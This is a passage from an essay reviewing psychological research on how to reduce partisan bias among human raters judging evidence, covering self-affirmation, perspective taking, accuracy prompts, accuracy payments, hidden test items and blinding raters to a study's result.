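The largest tests of self-affirmation have been in schools. A well-known 2006 experiment found that short affirmation essays improved the grades of Black pupils in the United States. FORRT's *Reducing the Racial Achievement Gap* lists three later replications, all unsuccessful, one of them precise enough to rule out a benefit above 0.10 standard deviations. Although grades are very different from ratings of evidence, the effect on grades looked strong in a small study and then shrank or disappeared when others repeated it at scale, and the political experiments seem to be following the same pattern.

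### Using the exercise with raters

Time is a lesser obstacle. Rating 1,000 items with three raters each, at 40 ratings per session, would take 75 sessions, so a ten-minute exercise at the start of each session would add 12.5 hours. That is a third of the estimate for a consider-the-opposite prompt on every item. Repeating the exercise before each rating would take 500 hours, which is far too long, so its effect would have to last for the whole session. The experiments of 2000 did not test whether it would, because each participant judged one report or one debate soon after writing. *Affirmed yet unaware* (2009) mentions a shorter alternative, in which people fill in a scale about a value instead of writing, but this may have even less effect than a 30-second paragraph.

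Repeating the exercise over weeks is a harder problem. A rater who works five days a week and writes about a new value each day, starting with the most important, will use up a list of 11 in just over two weeks and will hardly care about the last few. Raters who went back to the same value would soon write the same paragraph again. They will also wonder why an employer wants to know about their friendships. The cover stories that worked for one laboratory session would be dishonest, and raters would no longer believe them by the tenth session.

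The exercise may not be pleasant either. In Hanel and colleagues' experiment, people who had written about their most important value felt more grateful and empathic than people who had written about drinks, but also sadder, more vulnerable and less content. The differences were moderate and probably harmless if the exercise is done once, but nobody has tested the effects of doing it every morning.

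Most of what raters see does not threaten anyone's identity. If an AI system cites a source for the boiling point of ethanol or the opening date of a bridge, the exercise should not help, according to self-affirmation theory. A designer could reserve it for sessions that cover only contested topics and are given to raters with strong views on them. Even then, a passage about the death penalty may threaten one rater but not another.

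Current evidence does not justify paying a panel to do self-affirmation exercises routinely. A research team with contested items and raters to spare could reasonably test the exercises in a trial. Raters would write for at least several minutes before the first item, while a control group would write for the same length of time about something dull. The trial should measure discernment as well as the gap, because raters who become more open to unwelcome evidence might also accept more of it when it is bad.

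## Asking raters to take another person's perspective

Trying to see an issue as an opponent sees it takes a minute or two and needs no cover story. It is also common advice for settling disagreements, so a designer may be tempted to add a line to the rating form such as "Now think how someone on the other side would see this." Whether the line helps will depend on what raters do when they read it, because the phrase covers several different exercises. A supporter of the death penalty who reads about the ten pairs of states could respond by:

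- imagining how an opponent feels, such as their horror that the state might execute an innocent person
- writing arguments as an opponent would, for example that no government should have the power to kill its citizens
- writing arguments against the death penalty in their own voice, for example that the money spent on executions would prevent more murders if it went to the police

Writing in one's own voice is the natural comparison for the other two exercises, though it isn't strictly perspective taking because it doesn't require imagining another person. In the best-known experiments on the subject, it worked better than arguing as an opponent would.

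### Arguing as an opponent would

Earlier research had suggested that people become more open to a view they reject after writing arguments for it. *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (Catapano, Tormala and Rucker, 2019) tested whether this works better when people first take the perspective of someone who holds the view. Its three experiments were preregistered and had 2,734 participants in total.

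The first had 484 Reddit users rate their support for universal health care from 0 to 100. The researchers told them they would discuss it with a 22-year-old white man from Ohio whose politics and view of health care were the opposite of theirs, but he did not exist and no discussion took place. According to Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019), the control group thought of reasons why someone might hold the opposing view. The perspective group pictured the man's life and feelings as vividly as they could, then wrote the reasons he might give. Everyone then rated their support again, along with how receptive they felt to the arguments they had just written.

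The control group's attitudes shifted by 1.52 points on average and the perspective group's by only 0.39. The perspective group also felt less receptive. The researchers found the same pattern in a repeat with 998 workers on Mechanical Turk. In the last experiment, with about 1,250 people, they changed the topic to universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, and dropped the expected discussion. The control group still shifted more, by 5.51 points compared with 1.72, so expecting an argument with a stranger can't be the whole explanation.

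In both cases, taking the opponent's perspective removed roughly 70 to 75% of the shift, but the shift was small to begin with. In *Why Putting Yourself in Their Shoes Might Backfire* (Waikar, 2019), Tormala said that the exercise had undone the benefit of writing the arguments but had not polarised people further.

The cause of the harm is less clear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* describes both groups as writing an argument that the partner might give. If that is right, the harm came from picturing the partner's life before writing.

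### Value congruence

The researchers explain this by value congruence, meaning how well an argument fits the values of the person considering it. A liberal told to imagine being a conservative comes up with typically conservative objections to universal health care, which don't appeal to a liberal. Without that instruction, the same person comes up with objections that a liberal could accept. Catapano told the Association for Psychological Science that people were good at the exercise and wrote arguments the other side might use, but those arguments didn't appeal to the people writing them.

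The direct evidence for this is modest. In the first experiment, the control group rated the fit between the arguments and their own values at 3.53 out of 7, and the perspective group rated it at 3.27. People also gave these ratings after writing, so they may have decided that the arguments fitted their values because they already found them persuasive. Later experiments on the framing of political messages used similar questions and had the same problem. A model with cause and effect reversed also fitted the data, though less well.

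The experiment on basic income tested this better by having some participants take the perspective of a person who shared their political ideology but disagreed with them on this one issue. The harm disappeared, and these participants moved further than the control group. Value congruence predicts this result, but Rucker suggested to Kellogg Insight that participants may instead have moved toward their own side because people dislike being at odds with it. That would be conformity, much like the shift toward a known audience in Tetlock's experiments. Asking raters to imagine an ally who likes the study could encourage it, which a designer would not want.

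All these measures concern opinions about policy and openness to arguments that participants made up themselves, and no participant rated a study. Probably only a narrower finding carries over to rating, which is that people find it easier to dismiss an objection when they have phrased it in somebody else's terms.

### Warmer feelings toward the other side

Perspective taking has a better record with prejudice. Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000), in *Perspective-taking*, found that it reduced stereotyping, both on a measure that people could consciously control and on one they couldn't. *What reduces prejudice in the real world*, a meta-analysis of field experiments, found that 34 interventions of various kinds, with 7,522 participants, improved attitudes toward minority groups by an average of 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.56). Perspective taking may have done better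 than bringing the groups into contact.

But perspective-taking does not always improve attitudes, and it sometimes makes hostility worse. These mixed results prompted a meta-analysis of 91 papers with 28,917 participants, described in Buonaiuto's *When will people take the perspective of other group members*. Buonaiuto's doctoral thesis, *Do You See What I See* (2024), concludes that the effect depends on the person's motivation and on the existing relations between the groups. According to *When Will People Engage in Perspective-Taking* (2026), asking people to take another person's perspective can provoke reactance, the urge to resist being told what to think.

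Some of the apparent benefit may also come from the comparison group. Experiments on empathy often compare people told to imagine another person's feelings with people told to stay objective. The meta-analysis *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) found that telling people to imagine the other person's feelings did not significantly raise their concern for that person, while telling them to stay objective lowered it.

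Muradova's *Empathy and Political Reasoning* (2025) reports the largest relevant experiment on political opponents, in which 2,014 British residents took part in 2019. Some read about a fictitious woman who disagreed with them about basic income, and half of these readers then wrote about what she might be thinking and feeling. Those who wrote felt more empathy for her, by a third of a standard deviation. When they later explained their own position, their reasoning was also more complex, by 0.13 standard deviations, according to software that counts types of words. Their views on basic income did not change. But Muradova cites a 2015 finding by Tuller and colleagues that perspective taking can make people less entrenched, so the effect on opinions may vary with the exercise.

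People can feel warmer toward those they disagree with without judging their evidence more fairly. For example, a supporter of the death penalty might come to see opponents as decent and humane but still look for flaws only in the studies that opponents cite. In *Social Perspective-Taking as a Catalyst*, 557 American adults read a post by a teacher who disagreed with them about compulsory lessons on climate change. When the teacher took the reader's perspective by opening with three arguments for the reader's position, readers thought the post fairer by 1.27 points on a five-point scale and expected to get on better with the teacher, by 0.57 points. Their opinion of the policy did not change significantly.

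Even if warmth did affect ratings, it might, like self-affirmation, make raters more generous to the other side's bad studies as well as its good ones. And a quoted passage about murder rates in neighbouring states usually doesn't mention anyone raters could feel warmly toward. In two studies, people who took the perspective of a member of an ethnic group liked that person more, but the effects did not extend to the group as a whole, so they seem unlikely to extend to a table of crime statistics.

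### Experiments closer to rating evidence

One experiment did measure how people judge arguments. It had 93 undergraduates read strong and weak arguments about climate change, only some of which fitted their beliefs. After each argument, half of the students rated its strength as they thought a climate scientist would, then gave their own rating. The others gave only their own. Taking the scientist's perspective eliminated the bias for weak arguments but not for strong ones.

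This is the most encouraging result for raters, but with large reservations. The students imagined an expert, who for most of them was probably not an opponent. They rated as the scientist first, and that rating may have anchored the next one. The groups were small, and the bias remained in ratings of good arguments with unwelcome conclusions, where it does the most damage. Still, a designer who wants to test perspective taking should probably start with this approach, by asking raters how a statistician with no view on the death penalty would rate a study's method.

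Two other studies are less useful here. Kotsogiannis, Spentza and Nega (2024), in *The Effects of Perspective Taking on Intellectual Humility*, had 174 students imagine an upsetting event, such as a friend's betrayal, from their own or another person's point of view. Those who took the other person's point of view scored higher on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's knowledge has limits (116 versus 110, on a scale from 22 to 154). But humility was unrelated to confirmation bias, and the students took the confirmation bias test before the exercise, so the experiment can't show whether perspective taking changes that bias. Müller and Scherr, in *Reducing the Bias*, studied the belief that media messages influence other people more than oneself. Among 431 participants, perspective taking reduced this belief for an undesirable message but did not change the corresponding misjudgment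 for a desirable one. Participants judged the messages' influence, not their quality.

### Guessing how the other side would rate a source

If a form asks, "How would someone on the other side rate this source?", a rater who supports the death penalty can answer without looking at the source's method. If the source is a study that found no deterrent effect, the rater can assume that opponents would like the result and therefore rate the study highly.

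People generally know the other side's usual arguments. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people on either side of debates about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit to give three reasons an opponent might offer. People who held those views then rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if they agreed with it at least as much as with a typical genuine argument. About 54% passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

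However, the researchers had first removed sarcastic and insulting remarks from many of the answers. One writer had described vaccine refusers as idiots who think they will become magnetic. This fits Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues' finding in *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents* that people assume their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons. A rater who pictures an unreasonable opponent may feel fair by comparison and see no need to reconsider their judgment.

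Knowing familiar arguments is also easier than predicting how an opponent would judge a particular study. In a series of experiments published in 2018, people tried to tell whether a smile was fake, whether someone was lying or which activities their spouse would enjoy. Taking the other person's perspective did not improve their accuracy and if anything reduced it, though it sometimes made them more confident. Talking to the other person did help. A designer who wants to know how opponents rate a study should therefore include some on the panel.

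A stereotype of opponents can distort ratings even while the bias seems to shrink. Suppose a rater, on a scale from 0 to 10, usually gives sound studies 8 when the result is welcome and 5 when it isn't, and gives unsound studies 5 and 2. The gap between welcome and unwelcome results is 3 points, and so is discernment, the difference between sound and unsound studies. The rater now guesses that opponents give 7 to any study whose result they like and 4 to any whose result they dislike, whatever the method, and averages that guess with their own rating. Sound studies now get 6 and unsound ones 4.5, whichever way the result points. The gap has vanished, but discernment has halved because half of each rating now comes from a stereotype that ignores the method.

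### Asking for an objection the rater accepts

The safer question asks for the strongest objection that the rater personally accepts as fair. It keeps raters in their own voice, as in the control condition of the 2019 experiments, and it keeps them looking at the study:

> Read how the researchers did this study and consider what rating you are inclined to give the method. Before you enter it, write down the strongest objection to that rating that you think is fair. The objection should be about the method, not about who would welcome the result. If you can't find one, write "none". Then enter the rating you now think is right, even if it hasn't changed.

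A supporter of the death penalty who is inclined to give a low mark might write that neighbouring states are a reasonable comparison because they have a lot in common. An opponent inclined to give a high mark might write that states may keep the penalty because they have many murders. Like the earlier prompts, this one suits raters on either side. It also suits raters with no view, for whom a question about "the other side" would make no sense. The form does not record raters' first inclination, so they have no stated verdict to defend.

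This wording is untested. Catapano and colleagues asked for objections to a political position, while this prompt asks for objections to a rating. The benefit they found was a few points out of 100 on a measure of opinion. Like consider-the-opposite, the prompt could also move well-founded ratings toward the middle of the scale, so a trial would have to measure discernment.

A motivated rater can also evade the prompt by choosing a weak objection, such as that the passage is short, and then dismissing it. Reviewers could check for this by reading a sample of the objections, without seeing the ratings or the study's result, and marking which ones a fair reader would take seriously.

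## Accuracy prompts and payment for correct judgments

Writing down an objection takes a rater about half a minute per item, while an accuracy prompt takes a few seconds and doesn't require the rater to make an argument. Researchers developed these prompts for social media, to remind people that truth matters just before they decide what to share.

The reminder is meant to make people less likely to share claims they don't believe. In an experiment published in 2021, 51.1% of Republicans said they would consider sharing a headline about the arrest of more than 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests, but only 15.7% rated it as accurate.

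*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* compares two explanations for why people share falsehoods. The inattention account is that people can tell true from false fairly well but forget to do so when deciding what to share. The other is that people share falsehoods knowingly, for instance because they are trolling. A reminder about accuracy should improve what inattentive people share but not what trolls share, since trolls already know the story is false. In a series of experiments, prompts did make people more discerning, which supports the inattention account.

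In the most common accuracy prompt, people rate the accuracy of a single nonpolitical headline before the sharing task begins. Researchers sometimes introduce the question as a pretest for a different study. Other prompts ask people how important accuracy is to them, tell them that most people value it, or give tips for spotting false news. *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* (Epstein et al., 2021) compared a range of prompts in experiments with 9,070 American social media users and found several that worked.

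### Pooled results and replications

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who did much of this research, pooled 20 experiments that their group ran in the United States between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average intention to share false headlines was 0.341 without an accuracy prompt and 0.309 with one, about 10% lower. For true headlines, the averages were 0.396 and 0.404, which did not differ significantly.

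Discernment in sharing, the gap between people's intentions to share true and false headlines, rose by 72% after an accuracy prompt. The percentage is large mainly because the initial gap was so small. Even after the prompt, people's intention to share true headlines was only about a tenth of the scale higher than for false ones.

Pennycook and Rand included every eligible experiment their group had run, whatever the result, and analysed them all in the same way. Leaving out unpublished failures therefore can't have inflated the average. But because all the experiments came from one group, they can't show whether other researchers would get the same result.

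*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), describes mixed results from other researchers. One team at first failed to replicate the effect on COVID-19 headlines, then found a small effect after collecting more data. Another found no effect among American conservatives and Spanish far-right voters. Three of the statement's seven authors had previously published the argument that the prompts do little for conservatives. More recently, *Good news or bad news* (Wang, Jin and Li, 2025) reported that a brief prompt reduced the sharing of misinformation among high school students.

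The evidence on how long the effect lasts is also mixed. In eight of the pooled experiments, where people saw 20 to 30 headlines, the prompt raised discernment by 0.065 on the first four headlines and by 0.045 on the rest, a decline that was not significant. The team that struggled to replicate the effect found signs that it had worn off after several headlines. In an early field study on Twitter, by contrast, a single message improved the quality of the news people shared over the next 24 hours. Van der Linden and colleagues add that nudges seem to become less effective as people see more of them. This could limit their use with raters, since someone who works through 40 items a day would see many of them.

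### Whether the prompts work for Republicans

The argument about conservatives led to an adversarial collaboration between Pennycook, Rand and their colleague Cameron Martel and three of their critics, including van der Linden. In this method of resolving scientific conflicts, researchers with clashing models together design studies to test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*).

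Martel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, analysed 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. They ran 70 versions of the analysis, varying choices such as how to define a Republican and whom to exclude. In all 70, accuracy prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives. This makes it unlikely that the benefit came from a convenient choice of method, but the 70 results aren't independent confirmations because they use the same data.

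The critics were also partly right. A prompt to rate a single headline helped Democrats more than Republicans. This difference did not hold consistently under other definitions, exclusion rules and types of prompt, and was significant in half of the versions.

A prompt that affects one side more than the other could make a panel's combined ratings more biased. If a prompt makes opponents of the death penalty fairer but leaves supporters unchanged, the average gap per side shrinks, but the combined ratings may lean further toward deterrence because opponents' bias no longer offsets supporters'. A designer should check each side's gap separately before calling a prompt a success.

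### Advertising trials on Facebook and Twitter

People may not share what they say in a survey they would share. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports two large trials that measured real sharing. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, studied 33 million Facebook users. Over three weeks, they replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary adverts per treated user with accuracy prompts. On Twitter, an academic team bought adverts that showed users about three prompts a day.

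The Facebook figures in the table are changes in the proportion of users who shared any misinformation. The Twitter figures are changes in how many low-quality posts users shared or, in one experiment, how many protest hashtags they shared.

| Users | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, had shared misinformation in the previous week | First hour after a prompt | -2.6% |
| Facebook, same users | Three weeks | None detected |
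| Twitter, recent sharers whom the researchers targeted with prompts | 8 to 22 days | -3.7% |
| Twitter, recent sharers who saw at least one prompt | 8 to 22 days | -6.3% |
| Twitter, no recent sharing | 12 days | None detected |

These effects are about as large as those of other digital adverts, which people often scroll past. The prompts did not significantly reduce the sharing of other posts in either trial. Lin and colleagues conclude that frequent prompting is necessary, and the Twitter team used 50 different videos so that users would not learn to ignore them.

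The Facebook result depends on looking at the first hour, which is a reason for caution. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran Twitter campaigns for a different intervention, a video about emotional manipulation. They report in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* that the choice of time window could produce different and even opposite significant effects. Only about 7.5% of the targeted users had probably seen the video, so most of this variation was noise. It is still plausible that a reminder's effect would fade within an hour, since people's attention soon moves to something else.

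### Why a reminder may add little to a rating task

These experiments measured what people share, whereas raters judge whether evidence is good. According to the inattention account, a prompt works by bringing accuracy to mind, but a rater who has just read "How well could this study answer the question?" is already thinking about accuracy.

When selecting studies, Pennycook and Rand left out four experiments in which people rated the accuracy of each headline immediately before deciding whether to share it, because they considered this a different, "full attention" treatment. Raters are in a similar position because they are asked to judge every item.

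The pooled analysis had a second, equally discouraging result. For 15 of the experiments, Pennycook and Rand knew how accurate each headline seemed to people who had received no prompt. The prompt reduced sharing more for headlines that seemed less accurate, with an average correlation of .77. It apparently led people to act on judgments they would have made anyway. But in motivated evaluation, the judgment is biased. A supporter of the death penalty who sincerely thinks a contrary study is shoddy can take a reminder about accuracy as encouragement to mark it down.

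Few experiments have tested how accuracy prompts affect judgments of accuracy. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023) gave the prompt to some participants and asked others to judge accuracy. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a meta-analysis based on signal detection theory, includes 19,260 participants in its main analysis, of whom only 1,150 received accuracy prompts.

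The results of a recent experiment are somewhat more encouraging. *Combating misinformation* compared nine interventions in the same setting with 33,233 Americans and found that a wide variety of them improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. But people can get better at spotting false headlines without judging studies they dislike any more fairly.

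Accuracy prompts may be more useful when the rating question is not about accuracy. Raters often choose the better of two AI answers overall, and they may be thinking mostly about tone or length. This is much closer to scrolling through a news feed. A designer could start such a session with one practice item on a neutral subject, such as whether a cited study supports a claim about fertiliser. Asking a separate question about the evidence on every item would be more dependable, though, since raters can't answer it without thinking about accuracy and the answers are useful data.

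### Paying people to be accurate

Raters who already know that the task is about accuracy might care more about it if they are paid for correct answers. Political scientists first used such payments to test whether partisans really disagree about facts. In 2015, Bullock and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics. That year, Prior and colleagues found that payments also reduced partisan differences in reports about the economy. So did on-screen appeals to answer accurately, which suggests that a reminder can sometimes help even when the question is already about facts.

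Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) applied the method to news in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*. In the first of four experiments, 462 Americans judged whether 16 political headlines were accurate. Half of the headlines were true. Half favored Democrats and half favored Republicans. The researchers promised some participants up to a dollar, depending on how many headlines they judged correctly.

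Paid participants judged 11.0 headlines correctly on average, and unpaid participants 10.4. Payment had a clearer effect on bias. Unpaid participants' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for the eight headlines that suited their party than for the eight that didn't, and payment cut this difference to 16 points. Money is unlikely to have been the only motive, because participants needed 13 correct answers to earn even 50 cents, more than the average paid participant gave.

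Two-thirds of the difference remained. Some of that was probably honest disagreement, because partisans had read different news before the experiment and a payment can't change what they know. But some may have remained because a dollar was too little to overcome a strong wish for one answer.

Payment mainly increased belief in true headlines that suited the other party. In the first experiment, it raised acceptance of these headlines from 38% to 52%. Across all four experiments, its effect was *d* = 0.47 on these headlines and *d* = 0.17 on true headlines that suited the participant's own party. Payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, whichever party they suited.

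A panel with the same pattern would reject fewer sound studies with unwelcome results, but it would keep approving poor studies with welcome results. The designer would need another way to deal with that leniency.

Other rewards can also undo the benefit of paying for accuracy. In the second experiment, some participants could earn money both for judging accuracy correctly and for identifying headlines that their own party would like. Their discernment score (true headlines accepted minus false ones accepted) was 2.42, which was not significantly different from the 2.02 scored by people paid nothing. People paid only for accuracy scored 3.01. A company that pays raters for accuracy but also rewards them for agreeing with colleagues could easily lose the benefit of the accuracy bonus.

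### Belief or reported answers

Paying people for correct answers may change what they say without changing what they believe. A Republican who says that the economy did badly under a Democratic president may just be expressing support for their party, and may stop when paid to answer correctly. Bullock and colleagues interpreted their results this way and concluded that partisans' beliefs may differ less than their unpaid answers do.

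Payment could also lead people to guess which answers will be marked correct. Rathje and colleagues told participants that the correct answers came from non-partisan fact-checkers, so someone who distrusted fact-checkers could still earn money by predicting their verdicts. To test this explanation, the researchers included an unpaid group in the fourth experiment. This group read that most people value accuracy and that sharing inaccurate news harms one's reputation. The researchers also told them to be as accurate as possible and promised feedback at the end.

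Participants who were encouraged to be accurate but not paid accepted 44% of the true headlines that suited the other party, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% in the paid group. Since the unpaid participants had no money to gain by guessing the fact-checkers' verdicts, Rathje and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect of payment. Few paid participants admitted to giving answers they didn't believe.

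This evidence is reasonable but not decisive. People who expect feedback on their score may also want to match the marker's answers, and people may not admit to insincere answers. The unpaid appeal had no significant effect on overall discernment or partisan bias either, although the experiment was probably too small to detect effects of the expected size.

An insincere rating can still be useful. If a supporter of the death penalty privately dislikes a study but gives its method a fair mark to earn a bonus, the dataset improves. Guessing is a more serious problem, because a rater who is trying to predict an answer key may go by the fame of the journal instead of reading about the method. In the third experiment, the effects of payment looked smaller when the researchers removed the names of news sources from the headlines. The difference was not significant, and the experiment had little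 power to detect one, but we would expect such a difference if some paid participants used the source as a shortcut.

### When raters dispute the answer key

Paying raters for correct judgments works only as well as the answer key used to score them. Fact-checkers can establish whether a politician said something, but deciding whether a study of ten pairs of states is strong or weak evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime is partly a matter of judgment. The person who writes the key also has views on the death penalty, and these may influence that judgment.

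When raters are paid for matching an answer key, a rater who expects the key to list a sound study as weak will earn more by rating it weak too. Similarly, raters scored on agreement do better by matching their colleagues. Paid raters therefore learn the key-writer's opinion, and they learn it faster when the payments are higher.

This may also change who is on the panel. Raters who keep disagreeing with the key earn less, and some will leave. If most of those who leave hold the same view of the death penalty, the panel will become more one-sided, but its measured accuracy will rise because fewer raters disagree with the key.

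Raters should therefore earn nothing for matching a verdict on contested items. Their bonus has to depend on other items, with answers that people on both sides accept.

### Items with known answers

Some items have a correct answer that is beyond dispute because the designer put an error in them. For example, an AI system's answer might say that the murder rate was higher in the death penalty state in eight of ten pairs, when the quoted passage gives six. Or a passage might describe a study as a comparison of neighbouring states when its two groups come from opposite ends of the country. People can still disagree about whether such a flaw is serious enough to make a study unsound, so two experts with opposing views on the death penalty should judge each item separately, and the designer should use only the items they agree on.

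The test set has to include equal numbers of sound and unsound studies on each side of the question. If a set of eight has four unsound studies that all favour deterrence and four sound ones that all find against it, an opponent of the death penalty who judges only by the result will earn the full bonus. With two items for each combination of method and result, the same rater gets only half of them right.

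Raters should know that these items exist but not which ones they are. Before a session of 40 items, they could read:

> Eight of the studies in this session have a known answer that experts on both sides of the subject agree on. We won't tell you which eight. You earn 25 cents for each one you judge correctly, and 15 cents if you choose "can't tell from this passage". Your answers about the other studies do not affect your bonus. At the end, we will show you the eight answers and the reasons for them.

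The smaller payment follows Bullock and colleagues' idea of rewarding "don't know". A rater who is 55% sure can expect to earn 13.75 cents by answering, which is less than "can't tell" pays. At 60% the two choices are worth the same, and above that answering is worth more. If "can't tell" paid almost as much as a correct answer, raters would choose it all the time. Motivated raters might also use it mainly for sound studies they dislike, so the designer should count these answers separately for welcome and unwelcome results.

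The payment rule is worth stating exactly, even if this makes the instructions longer. *Reducing the causal illusion* notes that behavioural economists consider an experiment impossible to interpret if the rewards for each answer are unclear.

Getting three ratings for each of 1,000 items would take 94 sessions at 32 ordinary items per session. If raters answered three-quarters of the test items correctly and got nothing for the rest, the bonuses would come to about $141. The raters' time on the roughly 750 extra test items would cost more, since at two minutes each they would take 25 hours.

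Paying for each correct answer is better than setting a pass mark, because eight items are too few to judge a rater by. A good rater who gets 75% right in the long run will get five or fewer right in about a third of eight-item sessions.

However, paying for correct answers gives raters surprisingly little incentive to be fair. The rater in the signal detection example approves 90% of sound studies and 50% of unsound ones when the result is welcome, but 50% and 10% when it is unwelcome. On a balanced set, this rater is correct 70% of the time. If the rater applied one standard to all studies without getting better at spotting flaws, approving about 74% of sound ones and 26% of unsound ones, accuracy would rise only to 74%. Over the eight paid items, the rater would earn about eight cents more.

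Raters have much more to gain by getting better at finding flaws, which doesn't necessarily make them fairer. The feedback at the end may therefore improve fairness more than the payment does, especially if it shows raters their results for welcome and unwelcome studies side by side. A rater who approved both unsound studies they agreed with and rejected both sound studies they disagreed with will find that pattern hard to explain away.

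No experiment has shown that paying people for correct answers on hidden test items makes them fairer on the contested items around them. The method can only work if raters can't tell the test items from the rest, so both need the same subjects, length and layout. The answers will also leak, because raters see them after each session and talk to one another, so the designer will need a steady supply of new test items. If a test item describes an invented study, the feedback should say so, to keep raters from leaving with a false belief about a subject such as the death penalty.

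## Changing what the screen shows and in what order

Prompts, exercises and bonuses are meant to get raters to judge a study fairly even though they know what it found. A designer can also change what raters see. One option is to hide the result until raters have rated the method, so that their feelings about the result don't affect that rating. Another is to show them the case against a citation, so that they don't have to think of it themselves.

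### Rating a method before seeing the result

*Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) tested blinded evaluation in four preregistered experiments with 4,010 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political subject and then read how researchers had conducted a study of it. A random half rated the study's quality before learning its result, and the other half rated it afterwards. Celniker's dissertation describes the experiments in more detail.

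One experiment had 1,007 participants, 912 of whom passed the checks for the main analysis. Participants read about a study much like the one in the rater's example. It also had ten pairs of neighbouring states, but in eight of the pairs the murder rate was *lower* in the death penalty state. They answered eight questions on seven-point scales, such as whether ten pairs was an appropriate sample and how well murder rates measure violent crime. The table gives the average of those answers. The top and bottom rows are estimates for people whose belief in deterrence was one standard deviation below or above the average.

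| Prior belief that the death penalty deters crime | Rated before seeing the result | Rated after seeing the result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than average | 5.22 | 4.11 | -1.11 |
| Average | 5.20 | 4.71 | -0.49 |
| Stronger than average | 5.19 | 5.32 | +0.13 |

Participants who doubted deterrence and those who believed in it gave the study's method the same rating when they didn't know the results. Among those who knew the results, the two groups' ratings were 1.21 points apart, slightly more than one standard deviation. About nine-tenths of that gap came from doubters rating the method lower. Believers rated it slightly higher, but the increase was not significant. People with average beliefs also rated it lower, probably because the average participant was fairly doubtful about deterrence.

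A smaller experiment with the same materials gave similar results. The bias was weaker in another experiment, on whether trigger warnings reduce anxiety. There, it depended on how much people supported the warnings, not on whether they thought the warnings worked.

In these three experiments, the result was always one that liberals would tend to dislike. The fourth, with 2,002 participants, also tested a result that conservatives would tend to dislike. Participants judged the meta-analysis of political bias by Ditto and colleagues, but with invented results in which either liberals or conservatives were about twice as biased as the other side. People who leaned liberal rated its quality 0.81 points lower when they knew it had found liberals more biased, and people who leaned conservative rated it 0.59 points lower when they knew it had found conservatives more biased. These reductions did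 not differ significantly. Knowing about a welcome result raised ratings by only about 0.2 points on either side.

Hiding the result did not make the two sides agree in this experiment. People who leaned liberal rated the method roughly 0.4 points higher than people who leaned conservative, even before they knew the result. Celniker suggests that the measure of political feeling also reflected trust in science or a preference for certain kinds of evidence. Blinding can remove only the bias that comes from knowing the result.

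In the fourth experiment, people who scored high on analytic thinking or described themselves as intellectually humble were no less biased than the rest, so a designer probably can't rely on recruiting raters with these traits instead of changing the screen. People who were more confident in their prior beliefs were more biased.

### Why knowing the result mostly lowered ratings

The experiments measured this asymmetry but did not explain it. Plausibly, most people accept a reasonable-looking method unless something, such as an unwelcome result, makes them look for faults. This would fit Edwards and Smith's finding that people work harder to refute arguments they disagree with. A welcome result would give readers no reason to look for faults, so they would rate the method as they would have without seeing the result. Ratings had room to rise, since blinded ratings averaged only about 5.2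 out of 7.

If this is right, the blinded ratings may have been too generous. A statistician might well have rated the study closer to the doubters' 4.11 than to 5.2, given the weaknesses of comparing ten pairs of states. Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) note more generally in *No Peeking* that an impartial reviewer can still miss flaws in research. None of the four experiments compared a sound study with an unsound one, so they can't show how blinding affects raters' ability to tell the two apart. A blinded rater may need some other reason to look for faults, such as a request to name the method's main weakness.

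### Preferences and prior beliefs

People who dislike a result often also find it surprising, and either reaction could lower their rating. Celniker therefore asked participants whether they supported the death penalty and whether they thought it worked. The answers correlated at .76, so their effects on the ratings were hard to separate.

In the experiment with 1,007 people, each answer on its own predicted much of the difference between blinded and unblinded ratings. When Celniker put both into one model, each effect was still significant but much smaller. Most of the bias therefore came from whatever the two answers had in common. The same pattern appeared in the fourth experiment with feelings about the parties and beliefs about which side was more biased. The emotions participants reported on reading the study explained almost none of the bias, though participants may not have reported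 their emotions fully.

The distinction matters for the Bayesian objection because a surprised reader might fairly suspect a hidden flaw, but a reader's wishes are not evidence of whether a study is sound. Preferences had some effect of their own, so fair inference probably can't explain all of the bias, though nobody can say how to divide the large part that preferences and expectations share. It would also be strange to infer from the researchers' findings that ten pairs of states were a less appropriate sample.

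Hiding the result keeps both surprise and dislike from affecting the rating of the method, so a designer who does this doesn't have to settle this question. The designer also doesn't need to know which way each rater leans, as they would to ask one rater for strengths and another for weaknesses. Celniker gives the example of hiring, where earlier research found a bias against women and more recent replications found one against men. Hiding applicants' names works against bias in either direction.

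### What happens when raters learn the result

After participants had rated the method and seen the result, in either order, they rated the study's credibility, including how believable the result was and how far they trusted the researchers. Some of the benefit of blinding carried over to these ratings. In the experiment with 1,007 people, opponents of the death penalty who rated the method blind rated it 1.09 points higher than opponents who saw the result first. Their credibility ratings were 0.55 points higher, about half the difference in method ratings.

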